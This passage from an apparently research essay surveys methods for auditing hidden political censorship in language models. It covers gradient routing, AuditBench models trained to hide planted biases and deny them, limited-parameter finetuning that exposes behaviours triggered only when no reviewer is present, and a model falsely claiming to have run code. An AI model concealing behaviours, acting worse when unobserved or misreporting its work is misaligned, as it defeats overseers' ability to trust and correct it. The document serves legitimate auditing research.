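In a good version of the experiment, researchers would teach several copies of one model the same facts about an invented country, which pre-training can't have covered. They would then train one copy to replace those facts with praise for the government, using a gate confined to a small, known set of weights. They would give a second copy an equally strong slant by training it on mild examples on many subjects, with the changes spread through the network, and leave a third without a slant. Other researchers would then try to identify each copy without knowing which was which. If a method failed this test, there would be little reason to trust its results on Qwen.

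No published study appears to have run such a test on a political stance, but several have developed parts of one. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, injected new information into a small, known set of weights to check whether localisation methods identified those weights.

Gradient routing could confine a whole behaviour to a chosen part of a network. In ordinary training, every example can adjust every trainable weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these adjustments so that chosen examples change only a chosen region, which researchers can later delete. The early experiments used models with at most five billion weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the method to models with 8 and 32 billion weights by freezing the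 original model and routing the chosen examples' adjustments to small added modules.

Planting a distributed stance is harder, because training without such restrictions may produce a compact solution. Researchers could instead use gradient routing to send different examples to many separate regions, which would force the stance to spread across them. The stance would still be artificial, but researchers would know which regions held it.

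### What auditors find in planted models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of models with planted behaviours, tests whether auditors can discover what a model does, but not whether they can locate the behaviour in the weights. It contains 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is being sceptical of AI regulation when someone asks about specific laws. The researchers planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess to them.

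An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of the audits. The rate rose to 58.0% with the most successful tool, which used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models trained on conversations.

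Activations can still help, as in audits of the model that opposed AI regulation. For the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the agent found the bias in one of 16 audits by chat alone and in eight when it could also see features from a sparse autoencoder. Features related to AI governance led it to ask about that subject. But it did better with two of the tools that only prompt the model, finding the bias in 15 of 16 audits with each.

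Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They gave each model and its original version random web text unrelated to the training subject, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The difference usually revealed the subject. An AI agent with this information identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models after at most five questions. Without it, an agent that could ask 50 questions identified the aim for 39%.

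Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every example concerns baking, a constant push towards baking improves the model's predictions. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data made the traces too weak for the agent to use, though some models then learned the false facts less well.

A gate planted using only refusals about Tiananmen would probably leave a similar trace. A method might then succeed by detecting a constant Tiananmen signal, but fail on Qwen, whose fine-tuning covered far more than politics. The *AuditBench* results fit this concern. The activation tools helped with models trained on 40,000 documents about the planted behaviour, but not with models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary. The two training methods differ in other ways too, so the ordinary conversations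 may not be the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerges more diffusely.

### Training a little to reveal a hidden answer

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have a method that could test for a hidden answer without finding or deleting anything. They fine-tune a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. If the weights already contain the behaviour behind a trigger, this should be enough to bring it out. If they don't, the model should need more weights to learn it. The researchers measure

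recovery = behaviour score with some weights trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

so a model that scores 30 with 5% of the weights trained and 60 with all of them has a recovery of 0.5.

The first test used models that behaved badly only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. Ten ways of provoking the behaviour failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. With 5% of the weights trained, the models with the hidden behaviour showed it more than the controls did in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models, including one that opposes AI regulation, from the model they were made from. Training too few weights taught the models nothing, and training all of them removed the difference.

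The method can also recover behaviour that wasn't planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B occasionally claims to have run code that it couldn't have run, though only a very large search had found prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the trainable weights updated, recovery was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had ever found.

For political censorship, researchers could train Qwen on frank answers about some sensitive subjects and test it on others. If Qwen quickly began answering frankly about those too, that would suggest that the frank answers already existed behind a gate, provided that a comparable model without the facts took longer. Qwen might also learn quickly because it already writes frankly about massacres in other countries, so the test should check for specific facts that the training examples didn't supply. Kane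 and colleagues haven't compared their method with alternatives in a realistic audit.

### How a verdict goes wrong

Too few prompts can create or hide a difference. In Frank's screen of 46 models, one changed answer out of eight moved a model's score by 12.5 percentage points. With eight questions of each kind, one version of DeepSeek-V3 seemed to censor Chinese subjects 75 points more often than parallel ones, but with 32 it seemed to censor them 3 points less often. The gap for a model from the Chinese company MiniMax fell from 61 points to zero.

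A rough margin of error for the gap between two equal sets of *n* independent questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the censorship rate. At a rate of 50%, the margin is 49 points with eight questions of each kind and about 25 with 32. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 190. Rates near 0% or 100% need fewer questions, and so can closely matched pairs. Asking the same question many times doesn't replace asking new ones. The reversal of the gap for Baidu's ERNIE is too large for chance alone, so the original eight questions probably also differed in kind from the larger set, or the service behaved differently the second time.

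Automated judges can bias the result as well as add noise. When Frank compared them with a human rater, both Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 classed more answers as evasive than the human did. Haiku classed 32% of 96 answers as evasive in the Communist Party's favour, compared with the human's 16%. About half of Gemini's extra cases were answers that the human considered partly factual. If ablation weakens the gate, it may release such incomplete answers, and Gemini could class them as evasive, making the censorship appear intact. Human raters can also disagree about evasion. On another set of Chinese-language answers, two raters agreed perfectly about refusals, but their agreement on evasion was only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

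Strong steering can change an answer by forcing the network into a state it would never reach by itself. The steering vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times the size of the natural change in activations in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Vectors of the natural size did almost nothing. In Qwen, several other directions of the same size as the successful vector also worked, so the result didn't show that the chosen direction was special. At the highest strength Frank tried, Qwen3-8B's text became less coherent. Researchers should therefore report the whole range of strengths, compare their direction with others of equal size, and check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

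Redundancy, like self-repair, can make a gate look like a distributed stance. If either of two heads is enough to trigger a refusal, a ranking based on single removals puts both near the bottom, and the removal curve stays flat until both are gone. Testing groups of heads helps, as it did with Phi-4-mini's refusals, but that model's 768 heads form 294,528 possible pairs and far more groups of ten, so researchers can test only some of them. Which heads they choose depends partly on the measure they use. The candidate gate in Qwen3-8B, which Frank identified by copying activations between prompts, ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output.

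A gate may also share components with the knowledge it controls, which may be one reason Qwen3-8B lost its facts under ablation. Similar damage occurs with memorised text. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) cites benchmarks by Chang and colleagues showing that localisation methods can find neurons that help a model recite a passage, but that removing them often affects its memory of other passages too. Researchers can check whether the altered model can still recall the basic facts, such as which events match which dates, before concluding that no answer lay behind a refusal. If it can't, they need a weaker or more precise intervention.
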